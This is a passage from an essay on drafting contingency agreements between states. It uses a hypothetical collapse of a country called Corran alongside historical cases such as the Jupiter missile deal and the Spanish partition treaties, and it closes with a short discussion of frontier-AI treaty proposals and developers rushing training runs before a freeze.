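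The Soviet Union broke up less than five months after signing START, and the treaty took effect only in 1994, after Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had taken on the Soviet Union's obligations under it. Aster and Brill have planned for Corran's collapse, but they should also say who would take on either party's promises if it collapses first.

New START, a later treaty between the US and Russia, had a similar withdrawal clause. In 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation, rather than withdrawing under that clause, and accused the US of non-compliance. The treaty has since expired.

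| Agreement or proposal | Duration | Notice needed to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| START (1991) | 15 years, with a possible 5-year extension | 6 months |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months |
| Proposal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 4 months |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Unlimited, with a review every 3 years | 12 months |

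The two AI proposals differ on how much notice a state must give before leaving because they guard against different dangers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. MIRI wants 12 months so that the remaining members can make sure the departing state cannot build superintelligence. That state would have to help them remove or disable its AI chips. A government leaving to race would have strong reason to refuse, and might well leave without giving notice.

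The rule for a deadlock may matter more than the length of the notice. Under the five-year proposal, a new organisation would recommend conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end, so a government that wanted to race could reject every set of conditions and wait for the agreement to end. Under MIRI's draft, the limits would continue until the US and China both accepted a change, so a government that feared losing a race could block any relaxation for as long as it stayed in the treaty.

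A party that the event has strengthened might also claim that the new situation releases it from its promise. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sometimes lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The parties to a contingency agreement did foresee it, because they described it in the trigger. Brill would therefore have a weak legal case if it argued that Corran's fall had cancelled the agreement, although no court could force it to comply.

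The neighbours could agree that Aster must leave the depot unless Brill consents to a longer stay. But Brill might then demand a concession on the port while half the weapons were still there. To avoid this, they could allow Aster one 30-day extension without Brill's consent, as long as Brill's officers could enter the depot and count the remaining shells.

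## Choosing between a secret and a public agreement

Aster and Brill have denied from the start that they have any agreement about Corran, but every safeguard they add means more people know the secret. If they published the text, they would no longer have to worry about leaks. Whether publishing is wise depends on who needs to rely on the promises. The two governments can rely on a text that only they have seen, but their successors and Corran's other neighbours can't.

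### What secrecy makes possible

The most obvious reason for secrecy is to avoid alarming the absent party. Corran's ruler considers Brill a friend and keeps most of his army on Aster's border. If he learned that Brill had been discussing his fall with Aster, he might move troops to Brill's border or close the port. *The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith, 2025) formally models this kind of revelation. An alliance pools its members' strength, but news of it also shows other states who is on whose side. When states are very unsure about each other's loyalties, the second effect can outweigh the first, and allies may hide their agreement even though a hidden alliance can't deter an enemy.

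Secrecy achieves much less if the absent party already expects the worst. A ruler who assumes his neighbours have plans for his fall learns little when he hears of one, and might even be relieved to read that neither neighbour intends to annex his country. Keeping up a friendly front also has drawbacks. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public story, and rejects the usual assumption that a hostile state could do the same without giving anything up. Brill, for example, can't openly rehearse a response to Corran's collapse while its president is toasting Corran's ruler.

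Leaders can also make concessions in private that their own public would punish. Suppose Brill's voters regard both banks of Corran's river as historically theirs, so a president who publicly promised to stay on one bank would probably lose the next election. Theories of crisis bargaining often treat such punishment as a reason to make threats publicly, because a leader who can't back down is easier to believe. But in Kurizaki's model (*Efficient Secrecy*, 2007), a private threat can work just as well despite being less credible, because the leader who receives it can give way without being humiliated at home. Privacy would protect Brill's president in the same way, at least for a while, but if voters found out later, he would have to answer for the deception as well as the concession.

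It is less obvious why Aster should believe a private promise. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2013 that a secret assurance can be credible because exposure would hurt the leader who gives it. Brill's president gives Aster a secret that could end his career, a risk he would be unlikely to take unless he wanted the deal to work.

In the two-period dispute over the strait, Brill would keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it were greater than 0.1. Suppose the penalty would be 0.3 if Aster exposed Brill and people believed Aster over Brill's denials, and there is a 50% chance that they would. The expected penalty from exposure is then 0.15, which is enough. But exposure would embarrass Aster too, since it also planned for Corran's fall. Once Brill had broken the promise, Aster might gain nothing by revealing the agreement and prefer to keep quiet. Brill can foresee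 this and may doubt that Aster would carry out the threat. The threat would also fail if Corran's fall made Brill strong enough to ignore a scandal, which is when Aster would need it most.

Some evidence suggests that governments pay attention to private messages. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) used machine learning on more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to see what influenced the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Private statements had a larger effect than public ones, which were noisier, but actions had the largest effect. This was only one crisis, seen from one capital, and judging whether a rival is willing to fight is different from judging whether it will keep a promise of restraint. Still, Brill would be wise to back its private assurance with an action Aster could see, such as moving its army's bridging equipment away from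 the river.

### What secrecy costs

A secret agreement can't deter or reassure anyone who doesn't know about it, and it may lead them into a war they would have avoided. Suppose Aster has a secret defence pact with a powerful state and disputes a prize worth 1 with a rival. Aster knows it has an 80% chance of winning a war. The rival, unaware of the pact, thinks Aster's chance is 50%. If war costs each side 0.1, Aster will insist on at least 0.7 of the prize and the rival on at least 0.4. No division can satisfy both, although the rival would have settled for as little as 0.1 if it had known about the pact.

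This problem is smaller for the agreement about Corran, because its main purpose is to keep Aster's and Brill's soldiers apart. But if a third neighbour saw Aster's specialists cross the border, it wouldn't know that they had promised to leave within 90 days and might send in its own army.

Successors may also fail to honor a secret agreement. In November 1972 and January 1973, President Richard Nixon privately wrote to South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, promising that the US would retaliate if North Vietnam violated the coming peace agreement. In the second letter, he promised to respond with "full force". These assurances helped persuade Thieu to accept terms he thought dangerous. Later in 1973, Congress cut off funds for fighting in Indochina, and Nixon resigned the following year. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, President Gerald Ford did not send bombers,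 and South Vietnam fell.

Publishing the letters would probably not have saved South Vietnam, because Congress was tired of the war. But Congress might well have disowned the promise at once, and Thieu would then have known in early 1973 how little he could rely on it.

A foreign ministry can pass a secret promise on to the next government, but it can't make a legislature feel bound by it. Donaldson (2017), in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*, mentions an arrangement between the US and Japan that consisted of a long series of diplomatic messages. Under this "Gentlemen's Agreement" of 1907 and 1908, Japan limited the emigration of its labourers to the US. The Americans had wanted a treaty approved by the Senate, but this would have exposed Japan's government to criticism at home for surrendering rights under an earlier treaty. Officials in both countries kept the arrangement going for about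 sixteen years, but Congress had never approved it, and in 1924 it passed a law that excluded Japanese immigrants.

Outsiders can't easily punish a breach of terms they have never seen. If the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong had been secret, other governments would have had to rely on Britain's account of what China had promised. The parties to a secret agreement can still punish each other and show the text to an arbitrator, but they give up most of the pressure that could come from outsiders.

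Secrecy also lets a few officials commit a country without its consent. If Brill's promise about the port leads to a war, its citizens will fight in it and pay for it. A democracy can partly address this by showing the text to a small committee of legislators in a closed session. The committee can object to a reckless promise, though its members can't tell voters what they have approved.

### Secret alliances in the historical record

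In *Secrecy among Friends*, Kuo (2020) reports that over 80% of the ties between allied states were partly or completely secret between 1870 and 1916. Outside that period, secret alliances were rare. Kuo argues that allies worry about their rank. If a state has a secret pact with one partner and then signs a public one with another, the first partner will suspect that it matters less. The first partner therefore presses the state to keep later pacts secret too.

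Kuo tested this statistically and found that states already in secret pacts were more likely to choose secrecy in their next alliance. The result held when he accounted for states' influence on one another and for the distortion caused by treating alliances with several members as sets of pairs. If he is right, a government that signs one secret agreement for flexibility may find it harder to sign public ones afterwards.

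But the same wave of secrecy has other explanations. In a later book, *Following the Leader*, Kuo found that in any given year 75% of states pursue the same alliance strategy, because they converge on one they regard as legitimate. States may therefore have chosen secrecy largely because it was normal at the time. Bils and Smith instead attribute the secrecy to uncertainty about who was on whose side in a world of several great powers. They think secret alliances almost disappeared during the Cold War because two clear blocs had formed and nuclear weapons had made public alliances much better deterrents. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because there is only one large wave of secret alliances to study.

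Bas and Schub (2016) examined whether secret alliances make conflict more likely. These alliances are useful to study because historians can now see strength that opponents couldn't see at the time. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are stronger than its opponent expects, as in the example of Aster's overseas ally. Bas and Schub concluded that the resulting mutual optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict.

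But a government that expects a war soon has more reason to look for an ally, and perhaps more reason to hide the alliance. Secret alliances could therefore precede wars even if the secrecy did no harm. Researchers also can't count agreements that nobody has discovered, and a secret deal that kept two armies apart and then lapsed may have left fewer records than one that led to a war.

These studies also deal with allies, who hide strength, whereas Aster and Brill are rivals hiding a promise of restraint. A third country that underestimates their restraint may prepare for a war that never comes, but this mistake won't make them look weak and tempt it to attack. The evidence from Bas and Schub is therefore a stronger warning against Aster's secret defence pact than against its agreement with Brill.

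### What the law requires

During the First World War, many people blamed secret treaties for the conflict. In late 1917 Russia's new Bolshevik government published agreements in which the tsar and his allies had divided up territory they hoped to win. The following January, President Woodrow Wilson began his Fourteen Points by calling for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at".

The founders of the League of Nations made this a strict rule. Article 18 of its Covenant required members to register every new treaty for publication, and no treaty would be binding until it was registered. Donaldson notes that Wilson contributed the part about binding force.

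France and Belgium tested the rule almost at once. In September 1920 they made a military accord on how to respond to a German attack. They registered the letters approving the accord but kept its military terms secret. The League's secretary-general, Eric Drummond, concluded that he would have to take the two governments' word that the terms were consistent with the Covenant.

In 1921 a committee of lawyers proposed a weaker penalty, under which states could not invoke an unregistered treaty before the League or its court. The founders of the United Nations later chose much the same penalty. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register every treaty as soon as possible, and bars parties from invoking an unregistered treaty before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

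This penalty is fairly mild. Azaria explains in *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* that a secret treaty is as binding as a public one. In a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court held that failing to register an agreement does not affect its validity. If one party breaks a secret promise, the other can lawfully suspend some of its own obligations without publishing either the promise or those obligations. It can also go to a court outside the UN system, although the case might well make the treaty public.

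So Aster could still suspend its trade treaty with Brill if Brill crossed the river, but it probably couldn't ask the International Court to enforce the river line.

An unlawful plan is still unlawful when it is kept secret. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel met secretly at Sèvres, outside Paris, and agreed that Israel would attack Egypt. Britain and France would then demand that both armies withdraw from the Suez Canal, and intervene on the pretext of separating them. The Protocol of Sèvres had a trigger, a promised response and an absent party, but the signatories had arranged the trigger themselves. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, tried to have every copy destroyed, and later told Parliament that he had not known in advance about the Israeli attack.

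Sèvres seems to be unusual. Drawing on her 2017 research, Deeks argues in *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* that most secret agreements made since 1945 that have come to light are consistent with the UN Charter. Some regulated American and Russian nuclear weapons, for example, and others committed buyers of American arms to respect the laws of war. She thinks governments avoid unlawful terms partly because they fear leaks and partly because their lawyers are trained to look for a lawful option. She acknowledges that American agreements are probably overrepresented. Her conclusion also can't cover agreements that remain hidden, and governments presumably guard the most embarrassing ones best.

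American law also requires the government to tell Congress about its international agreements. Around 1970, Senate investigators discovered that the government had made secret commitments to several countries, including Laos, Thailand and Ethiopia. Congress responded in 1972 with the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the State Department to send it every international agreement within 60 days of the agreement taking effect. Classified agreements would go only to the foreign affairs committees, which had to keep them secret.

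Since 2023, US law has required the State Department to report international agreements to Congress every month, including non-binding documents likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. The department must also publish most texts within 120 days, but not classified ones. A president can therefore lawfully hide a binding agreement from the public but not from Congress. Non-binding documents that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies make under their own authority are exempt. This is a large gap, because an informal plan for a neighbour's collapse could easily be one of them.

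A president who failed to inform Congress might still bind the country under international law. According to Azaria, a state whose officials broke domestic law in making a treaty can escape it on that ground only if the violation was manifest and the rule was fundamentally important. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that violating even a constitutional limit on a head of state's power to sign treaties doesn't meet this standard unless the state has at least properly publicised the limit. A foreign government could thus have a sound legal claim based on a promise Congress had never seen, but Congress could still refuse to fund what was promised.

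### The secret promise about the Jupiter missiles

In October 1962, the US discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October, Khrushchev publicly offered to remove them if the US removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Many American officials already considered the 15 Jupiters there obsolete, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to give them up. But he feared that his allies would think he was trading away their security to protect American cities, and that American voters would see it as surrender.

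That evening Kennedy and eight advisers settled on a private assurance to accompany a public US promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiter missiles in Turkey would also be gone within four or five months, but that Moscow must not say so. The next day Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba without mentioning Turkey.

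The group didn't tell Vice President Lyndon Johnson, most of the committee managing the crisis, Congress, the Turkish government or the rest of NATO. Khrushchev tried to put the promise in writing, but Robert Kennedy returned the letter. According to Dobrynin, Kennedy said such a document could ruin his political career, which supports Yarhi-Milo's point that exposure can hurt leaders who give secret assurances. But returning the letter also deprived Moscow of the best evidence it could have used if the Kennedys had broken their word.

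The US kept its secret promise to the Soviet Union about a month late, dismantling the last Jupiter missile in Turkey in late April 1963 after telling the Turks that submarines in the Mediterranean would replace the missiles. But the promise was fairly easy to keep, because the missiles had little military value, the same leaders were still in office, and the Soviet Union was still strong enough to make trouble elsewhere if the US broke it. If Kennedy had been assassinated in November 1962 instead of a year later, Johnson would have inherited a promise he didn't know about.

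Concealing the deal did harm in other ways. Early in 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress that there had been no deal. A magazine article by two well-connected journalists accused Adlai Stevenson, Kennedy's ambassador to the UN, of appeasement for suggesting that the US give up the Jupiters. Khrushchev couldn't claim credit for what he had won, so he appeared to have simply backed down, and his colleagues held Cuba against him when they removed him from power in 1964.

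The most lasting harm from the secrecy may have been a false lesson. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later admitted that it had misled colleagues, allies and successors into believing that standing firm had been enough. Johnson, who soon had to decide how far to escalate in Vietnam, may have been among those misled, though nobody can say how much this belief influenced him. The public learned the truth slowly. Robert Kennedy's 1969 memoir played down the deal, and its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted twenty years later that he had removed a more explicit account.

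Secrecy was probably justified despite these drawbacks, because nuclear war was a real possibility. Keeping the secret for so long after the missiles were removed is harder to justify.

### Between secret and public

Kennedy may also have prepared a public way out. Rusk said in 1987 that the president had arranged for the UN secretary-general, U Thant, to propose the missile trade if the private approach failed. Kennedy could then have accepted a request from the UN instead of giving in to a Soviet demand. Several other arrangements like this keep some of the advantages of secrecy without hiding everything.

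Governments can admit that they have an agreement but keep its terms secret, as France and Belgium did in 1920. Their armies could then plan together without hiding that they were cooperating. But people who can't read the terms may imagine terms worse than the real ones. Many Flemish Belgians suspected that the accord could drag their country into French wars, and the two governments ended it in 1936.

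They can also publish some of the terms and keep the rest secret. Deeks describes how British and French lawyers put part of an agreement into a public document and the rest into secret "technical" ones. Aster and Brill could publish a promise that neither would annex any part of a neighbouring state, and put the terms on the depot and the river line in a secret document. The promise would reassure other countries, but Corran's ruler would wonder why his neighbours had made it.

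Sometimes everyone knows about an arrangement but nobody admits it. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a discussion of Austin Carson's book on covert conflict, describes public denial with a diplomatic "wink". This can also suit the party left out of the agreement. If Corran's ruler hears rumours of an agreement that both neighbours deny, he can ignore them without looking weak, whereas a public announcement might force him to respond.

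Unofficial talks let governments explore terms before they admit to negotiating. In January 1993 two Israeli academics began meeting officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Norway. If the talks had failed or become public, Israel could have said that the academics spoke only for themselves. Israeli officials joined in May, after the talks had made some progress, and the two sides signed the Oslo Accords publicly in September. Retired officers from Aster and Brill could meet in the same way to compare maps and work out where their armies would be most likely to collide. Their agreements would not bind either government, and each side would have to judge whether the other's officers knew what their government would accept.

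Two governments can also make matching announcements without signing anything. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both governments could act quickly because they had no treaty to negotiate or ratify, but neither had inspectors to check that the other had done what it announced. Aster and Brill could each announce a policy of keeping its troops on its own side of the river in any emergency in Corran. They could then give the order to their border commanders openly, without having to admit that they had discussed the line with each other.

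A more discreet version is for both sides to send the same promise to someone they both trust. In 1987 Qatar and Bahrain sent identical letters to the King of Saudi Arabia, who was mediating their dispute. As Azaria notes, both states later accepted that the letters formed an international agreement. Aster and Brill could each send a letter about the depot to a friendly president, and ask her to publish both if either side broke its promise. Aster would no longer have to decide whether to embarrass itself by exposing Brill, and a new government in either country could ask her what its predecessor had promised. But the president and her staff could also reveal the secret.

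## How an agreement can leak or hasten the event it provides for

Suppose a clerk in the friendly president's office copies Aster's and Brill's letters and sells them to Corran's ruler. The ruler now knows that his neighbours expect him to fall and what they plan to do about his weapons depot. His reaction could bring down his government sooner than if they had made no plan. Even an agreement that stays secret can be dangerous, because it can change how its signatories behave.

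### How the neighbours could bring down Corran

The absent party may weaken itself by reacting. Corran's ruler might send his best troops to Brill's border and leave the capital to battalions he hasn't paid. He might arrest every officer who has dined with Brill's ambassador, which gives the other officers a reason to start a coup before he arrests them too. These precautions seem sensible to him, but they make him more likely to lose the capital.

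Outsiders may also lose confidence in him. Suppose ten banks renew Corran's loans every month, and the government can manage if two refuse but not if three do. A banker who thinks the agreement is meaningless should still refuse if she expects three other banks to panic. News of the agreement could therefore bankrupt a government that might have lasted for years.

A signatory that gains from the event may push for it or stop preventing it, even if the agreement never leaks. Suppose that before the agreement, Brill expected Corran's fall to cost it 30 million crowns, mostly because of a likely clash with Aster. It therefore sold Corran fuel at a loss of 10 million a year to keep the government going. The agreement makes a clash unlikely and gives Brill the port, so Brill now expects to gain 5 million if Corran falls and no longer has a reason to subsidise the fuel.

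Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. The better an agreement manages a disaster, the less its signatories need to fear one. Insurers limit the problem by refusing to pay owners who burn down their own houses. Aster and Brill could similarly agree to hold the port's revenue in trust for Corran's next government, and to take the port away from Brill if it had cut off the fuel.

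Finally, a side that expects to lose out may attack first, as Aster did over the strait. An agreement can create that expectation. If a third neighbour learns that Brill will run the port after the collapse, it may seize the port now.

### A break-even test

Drafters can compare the harm that an agreement would prevent with the harm that it might bring about. Let p be the chance of the event without an agreement, H the loss if nobody manages it, and M the loss if the agreement works. Let q be the chance of a leak and L the direct cost of one, such as a diplomatic scandal. If the agreement raises the chance of the event by r, the expected loss is pH without it and (p + r)M + qL with it. The agreement pays only if

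r < (p(H − M) − qL) / M

Suppose Corran has a 10% chance of collapsing. A collapse would do 100 units of harm without the agreement and 40 with it. The agreement has a 30% chance of leaking, and a leak would itself do 10 units of harm. The agreement reduces expected harm only if it raises the chance of collapse by less than 7.5 percentage points.

Suppose the agreement adds 1 percentage point even if it stays secret, because Brill has less reason to keep Corran going. Suppose also that a leak would add another 30 points. With a 30% chance of a leak, the expected rise is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.10, so the neighbours would be better off without an agreement. If they could cut the chance of a leak to 10%, the expected rise would be only 0.04 and the limit would rise to 0.125, so they would be better off with one.

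| Chance of a leak | Expected rise in the chance of collapse | Most the neighbours can tolerate | Does the agreement pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.040 | 0.125 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.070 | 0.100 | Yes |
| 25% | 0.085 | 0.0875 | Barely |
| 30% | 0.100 | 0.075 | No |
| 50% | 0.160 | 0.025 | No |

The turning point is a leak chance of about 25%. If each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the neighbours can tell 29 people before the risk reaches that level. That might cover the two leaders, a few ministers and some liaison officers, but not 2,000 specialists. The specialists could train for a chemical accident without knowing which country they were training for.

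These numbers are invented, and the effect of a leak would be especially hard to estimate. The test is more useful for comparing situations than for judging a single one. If Corran had only a 2% chance of collapsing, the agreement would fail the test even with a 10% chance of a leak. If the chance of collapse were 50%, it would pass easily with a 30% chance of a leak. Secret plans for unlikely events are therefore the hardest to justify, unless the event would be much worse than this one.

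The test also assumes that the agreement still works after a leak. If a leak made it useless, so that a collapse did the full 100 units of harm, the neighbours could tolerate only about a 12% chance of a leak. Something like this happened to the plan to divide the Spanish empire.

### The partition of Spain, 1698–1700

Charles II of Spain ruled much of Italy, the southern Netherlands and an enormous overseas empire. He was often close to death and had no children. Louis XIV of France and the Holy Roman Emperor Leopold I, who ruled Austria, both had a claim to the succession through marriage, and neither could accept the other's family taking everything. William III, who was king of England and led the Dutch Republic, wanted to prevent a war and protect both countries' trade with Spain's colonies.

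In October 1698, France, England and the Dutch Republic signed the First Treaty of Partition. They chose Joseph Ferdinand, the young son of the ruler of Bavaria, as the main heir because his family was too weak to frighten anyone. He would get Spain, the southern Netherlands and the colonies. As *Spanish Succession, War of the (1701–1714)* explains, Louis's son would get Naples and Sicily as compensation, and Leopold's second son, Archduke Charles, would get Milan. France would also get some Tuscan ports and the Basque province of Guipúzcoa. Spain and Leopold were not parties to the treaty.

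Louis did not want the partition treaty published while Charles was alive, but Madrid soon found out. The Spanish court had already noticed how friendly the French ambassador Tallard had become with William. News of a partition then arrived through several channels from Holland, where, according to Michael's *The Treaties of Partition and the Spanish Succession*, nobody could keep a political negotiation secret. The English envoy in Madrid, Alexander Stanhope, reported that the Spanish would rather "deliver themselves up to the French or the devil" than see their empire broken up.

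On 14 November 1698, Charles responded with a will that left the entire empire to Joseph Ferdinand. The treaty had named the same heir, but the will gave nobody else a share. Louis had foreseen that if the boy had a royal will as well as the treaty, he could later say that foreign powers had robbed him as a child. If he owed his throne only to the treaty, he would have to accept its terms when he grew up. Louis had told Harcourt, his ambassador in Madrid, to prevent such a will, but Harcourt failed. Charles ordered his councillors to keep the will secret, but they failed, as the Dutch had, and Harcourt sent Louis the exact details within about a fortnight.

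Joseph Ferdinand died suddenly in February 1699. A secret article made his father the heir if the boy died without children, but its drafters had assumed that he would inherit first. Because he died before Charles, France and England concluded that the article no longer applied.

Louis and William negotiated again, and this time Louis could ask for more. Parliament had cut William's forces because the English expected a lasting peace and had long disliked standing armies, and Tallard had told Louis how little authority William had left. Under the Second Treaty of Partition, Archduke Charles would get Spain, the colonies and the southern Netherlands. Louis's son would get the share promised in the first treaty, plus the duchy of Lorraine, whose duke would move to Milan. Louis and William agreed on the plan in June 1699, and the Dutch joined them in signing the treaty in March 1700.

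Leopold had three months to accept the partition. If he refused, the signatories would choose another prince to receive his son's share. He refused, partly because he wanted Milan and partly because he thought he could get the whole Spanish empire. His ministers had seen how angry the Spanish were about partition. If Austria alone opposed dividing the empire, Charles might leave everything to the archduke. Spain's discovery of the plan had therefore given Leopold a new reason to reject it. Michael thinks that a treaty signed by all four powers would have been the best chance of avoiding a general war.

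In May 1700, the signatories officially informed Madrid. Charles flew into a rage, and the queen smashed everything in her room. The Spanish government ordered its governors abroad to stay in touch with Vienna and ask for Austrian help if they needed it. Leopold decided to enlarge his army, and Louis had been moving troops towards the Spanish border. A war over the succession might have started while Charles was still alive, but Louis calmed both courts by promising not to take hostile action against Spain.

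That autumn Charles made another will. Cardinal Portocarrero, who led the French party at court, persuaded him to leave the empire to Louis's grandson, Philip of Anjou. Under its terms, the empire had to stay in one piece and could never be united with France. Charles signed on 3 October and died on 1 November. If France refused the offer, the Spanish ambassador in Paris had orders to send the courier on to Vienna to offer everything to the archduke.

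Louis could now honour the treaty or accept the will. If he honoured the treaty, the archduke would probably take the entire inheritance, and Louis would have to fight Austria and Spain together for his share of Italy. He could not count on help from the English and Dutch, who had signed the treaty to avoid a war. If he accepted the will, France would gain no territory, but his grandson, rather than an Austrian rival, would rule Spain. He accepted the will in November.

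William wrote that he had never relied much on French promises, but hadn't expected Louis to break this one so openly. Parliament was less upset. The Tories had a majority in the Commons, and many of them preferred Philip as king of Spain to a treaty that would have given France Naples and Sicily. They were also furious that William had made the treaties without consulting Parliament.

In 1701 the House of Commons impeached four of the men it held responsible. The Earl of Portland had negotiated the treaties, and Lord Somers, as lord chancellor, had sealed a commission on which the negotiators' names were still blank. The other two were the Earl of Orford and Lord Halifax. The House of Lords acquitted Somers and Orford in June, when the Commons did not appear to prosecute them, and dismissed the other two cases. The impeachments came too late to influence Louis's choice, but they confirmed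 his suspicion that England would not have fought to carry out the treaty.

Austrian and French troops were fighting in Italy by the summer of 1701. England and the Dutch Republic declared war on France in May 1702, and the war lasted until 1714. The peace settlements divided the empire after all. Philip kept Spain and the colonies, while Austria got the southern Netherlands and most of Spanish Italy.

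### What the treaties caused

The treaties did not hasten the event they provided for. Charles was going to die childless whatever anyone signed, and he lived for two years after the first treaty. In the break-even test, p was already close to 1, so the treaties could hardly raise it. The harm came from Spain's response, which made the agreed division much harder to carry out.

The first treaty probably led to the will of 1698. The nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke thought the Spanish had the idea independently, but Michael disagrees. The timing supports Michael, since Charles made the will about a month after the treaty, when news of the partition had already reached Madrid. However, Joseph Ferdinand already had a strong hereditary claim, so Charles might eventually have chosen him even without the treaty.

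The treaties' influence on the will of 1700 is harder to judge. A French prince was popular in Spain before the first treaty, partly because the French ambassador was spending large sums to make him so. The clergy also supported him, and the Pope wrote to Charles on his behalf. But France had the strongest army near Spain and was one of the powers planning to divide it. Once Spain's main aim was to avoid a partition, giving the throne to Louis's grandson Philip had the added advantage of giving Louis a reason to defend the whole empire instead. The treaties therefore probably made Philip's selection more likely, but he might well have been chosen without them.

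Some war was likely anyway, because Leopold wanted the whole inheritance and was prepared to fight for it. England and the Dutch Republic might have stayed out, but Louis's later actions were the main reason they joined. He reserved Philip's right to the French throne in December 1700. In February 1701, French troops took over fortresses in the southern Netherlands that the Dutch relied on for protection. French companies began preparing to profit from Spanish trade. Shortly after England and the Dutch Republic allied with Leopold in September, Louis recognised the son of the deposed James II as king of England. He could have avoided most of these provocations even after accepting the will.

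The broken treaty made William trust Louis less, which may have made war slightly more likely. But if England, France and the Dutch had never tried to agree, they would still have faced a dying Spanish king, two powerful claimants to his throne and Spaniards who refused to let their country be divided. Their main mistake was to treat Spain as too weak to matter. Although Charles could not defeat their armies, he could choose his heir, and his choice led Louis to break the treaty.

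### Britain, Germany and the Portuguese colonies

Two centuries later, Britain and Germany agreed on what to do if Portugal, which had defaulted on part of its debt in 1892, could no longer afford its colonies. Britain was worried that its opponents in the Transvaal, in southern Africa, could import weapons through Delagoa Bay, a port in Mozambique. It wanted Germany to stay out of its dispute with the Transvaal, and Germany wanted territory in return.

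UK Parliament's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Germany regarding concessions* records that the two governments signed a convention on 30 August 1898 and ratified it five days later. If Portugal asked either of them for a loan, both would contribute. Portugal would pledge customs revenues as security, with Britain taking those of southern Mozambique and part of Angola, and Germany those of northern Mozambique, the rest of Angola, and Timor. A secret convention covered the possibility that Portugal would lose its hold on these colonies. Neither government would make claims in the other's areas, and together they would keep other powers out.

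Germany stood to gain territory if Portugal defaulted, so it had little reason to help Portugal recover and good reason to press it into borrowing more than it could repay. Britain would gain territory too, but its incentives were more mixed because Portugal was an old ally and already held the port that mattered most.

The Portuguese soon grew alarmed. Unlike Corran's ruler, they could avoid the trigger, because the plan depended on Portugal asking for a loan secured on its colonies. Portugal never asked for one, and it kept Angola and Mozambique until 1975. In this case, awareness of the danger may have made the event less likely.

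Britain then made a second promise that was hard to reconcile with the first. On 14 October 1899, days after war broke out with the Transvaal, it secretly reaffirmed its old commitment to defend Portugal and its colonies. In return, Portugal agreed to stop weapons from reaching the Transvaal through Delagoa Bay. This gave Britain what it needed from Portugal, so it had even less reason to want a default.

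In 1913 Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that Germans generally believed Britain had duped them in the 1898 agreement. Germany also interpreted the agreement very broadly. *The Anglo-German Negotiations over the Portuguese Colonies in Africa, 1911–1914* (1974) notes that Germany thought the agreement's rules on concessions covered even a British firm's permit to hunt whales near the Angolan coast. When the two countries tried to revise the agreement before the First World War, the German ambassador remarked that Britain seemed to want to be the colonies' medical adviser, whereas Germany was thinking of being their heir.

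The agreement stayed partly secret, but people still guessed at its terms. In December 1899, The Spectator dismissed the details in a German newspaper as "fantastic guesswork", then offered its own guesses about who would buy which half of Portuguese West Africa. In 1902 an MP asked whether Portugal or the House of Commons would learn the terms, and the minister declined to add to an answer the government had given in 1900 (Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, *HC Deb 22 October 1902 vol 113 c471*). *Colonies Not Menaced*, a newspaper report from March 1912, describes Portugal's prime minister denying that any Anglo-German treaty threatened the colonies. To calm the public, he published part of Portugal's treaty of alliance with Britain. A government that knows people expect it to fall may have to spend years reassuring them, even when they don't know what its neighbours have agreed.

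The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would sign a revised agreement only if the governments published it along with the earlier ones. The German government hesitated, and war broke out before the agreement was signed.

The 1898 agreement therefore did not hasten Portugal's default, although Germany would have welcomed one. Portugal controlled one of the triggers, and Britain had its own reasons to keep Portugal solvent. Drafters can copy both features by requiring the absent party to request help before a response begins, where practical, and by avoiding terms that leave every signatory better off if that party falls. Requiring a request would not have worked for Corran's weapons depot, because a government that has lost control of its capital may be unable to make one.

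### Rushing, hiding and theft before an AI jump

Developers have much more control over a capability jump than Portugal's creditors had over its budget, so an agreement about AI can more easily hasten its own trigger. Suppose the US and China agree to stop training larger models once AI research has doubled in speed, but let companies keep using models they have already trained. A company that expects the trigger in January, and had planned a large training run for March, has a strong reason to start in September instead. Its competitors have the same reason. Their new models speed up research, and the trigger arrives in November instead of January.

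The freeze encourages developers to rush training runs before it begins, because it prolongs a temporary lead. The parties could avoid this by also suspending the use of models trained in the 90 days before the trigger, which would leave a last-minute run with little value. The Antarctic Treaty removed a similar incentive to rush to build bases in support of territorial claims. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim.

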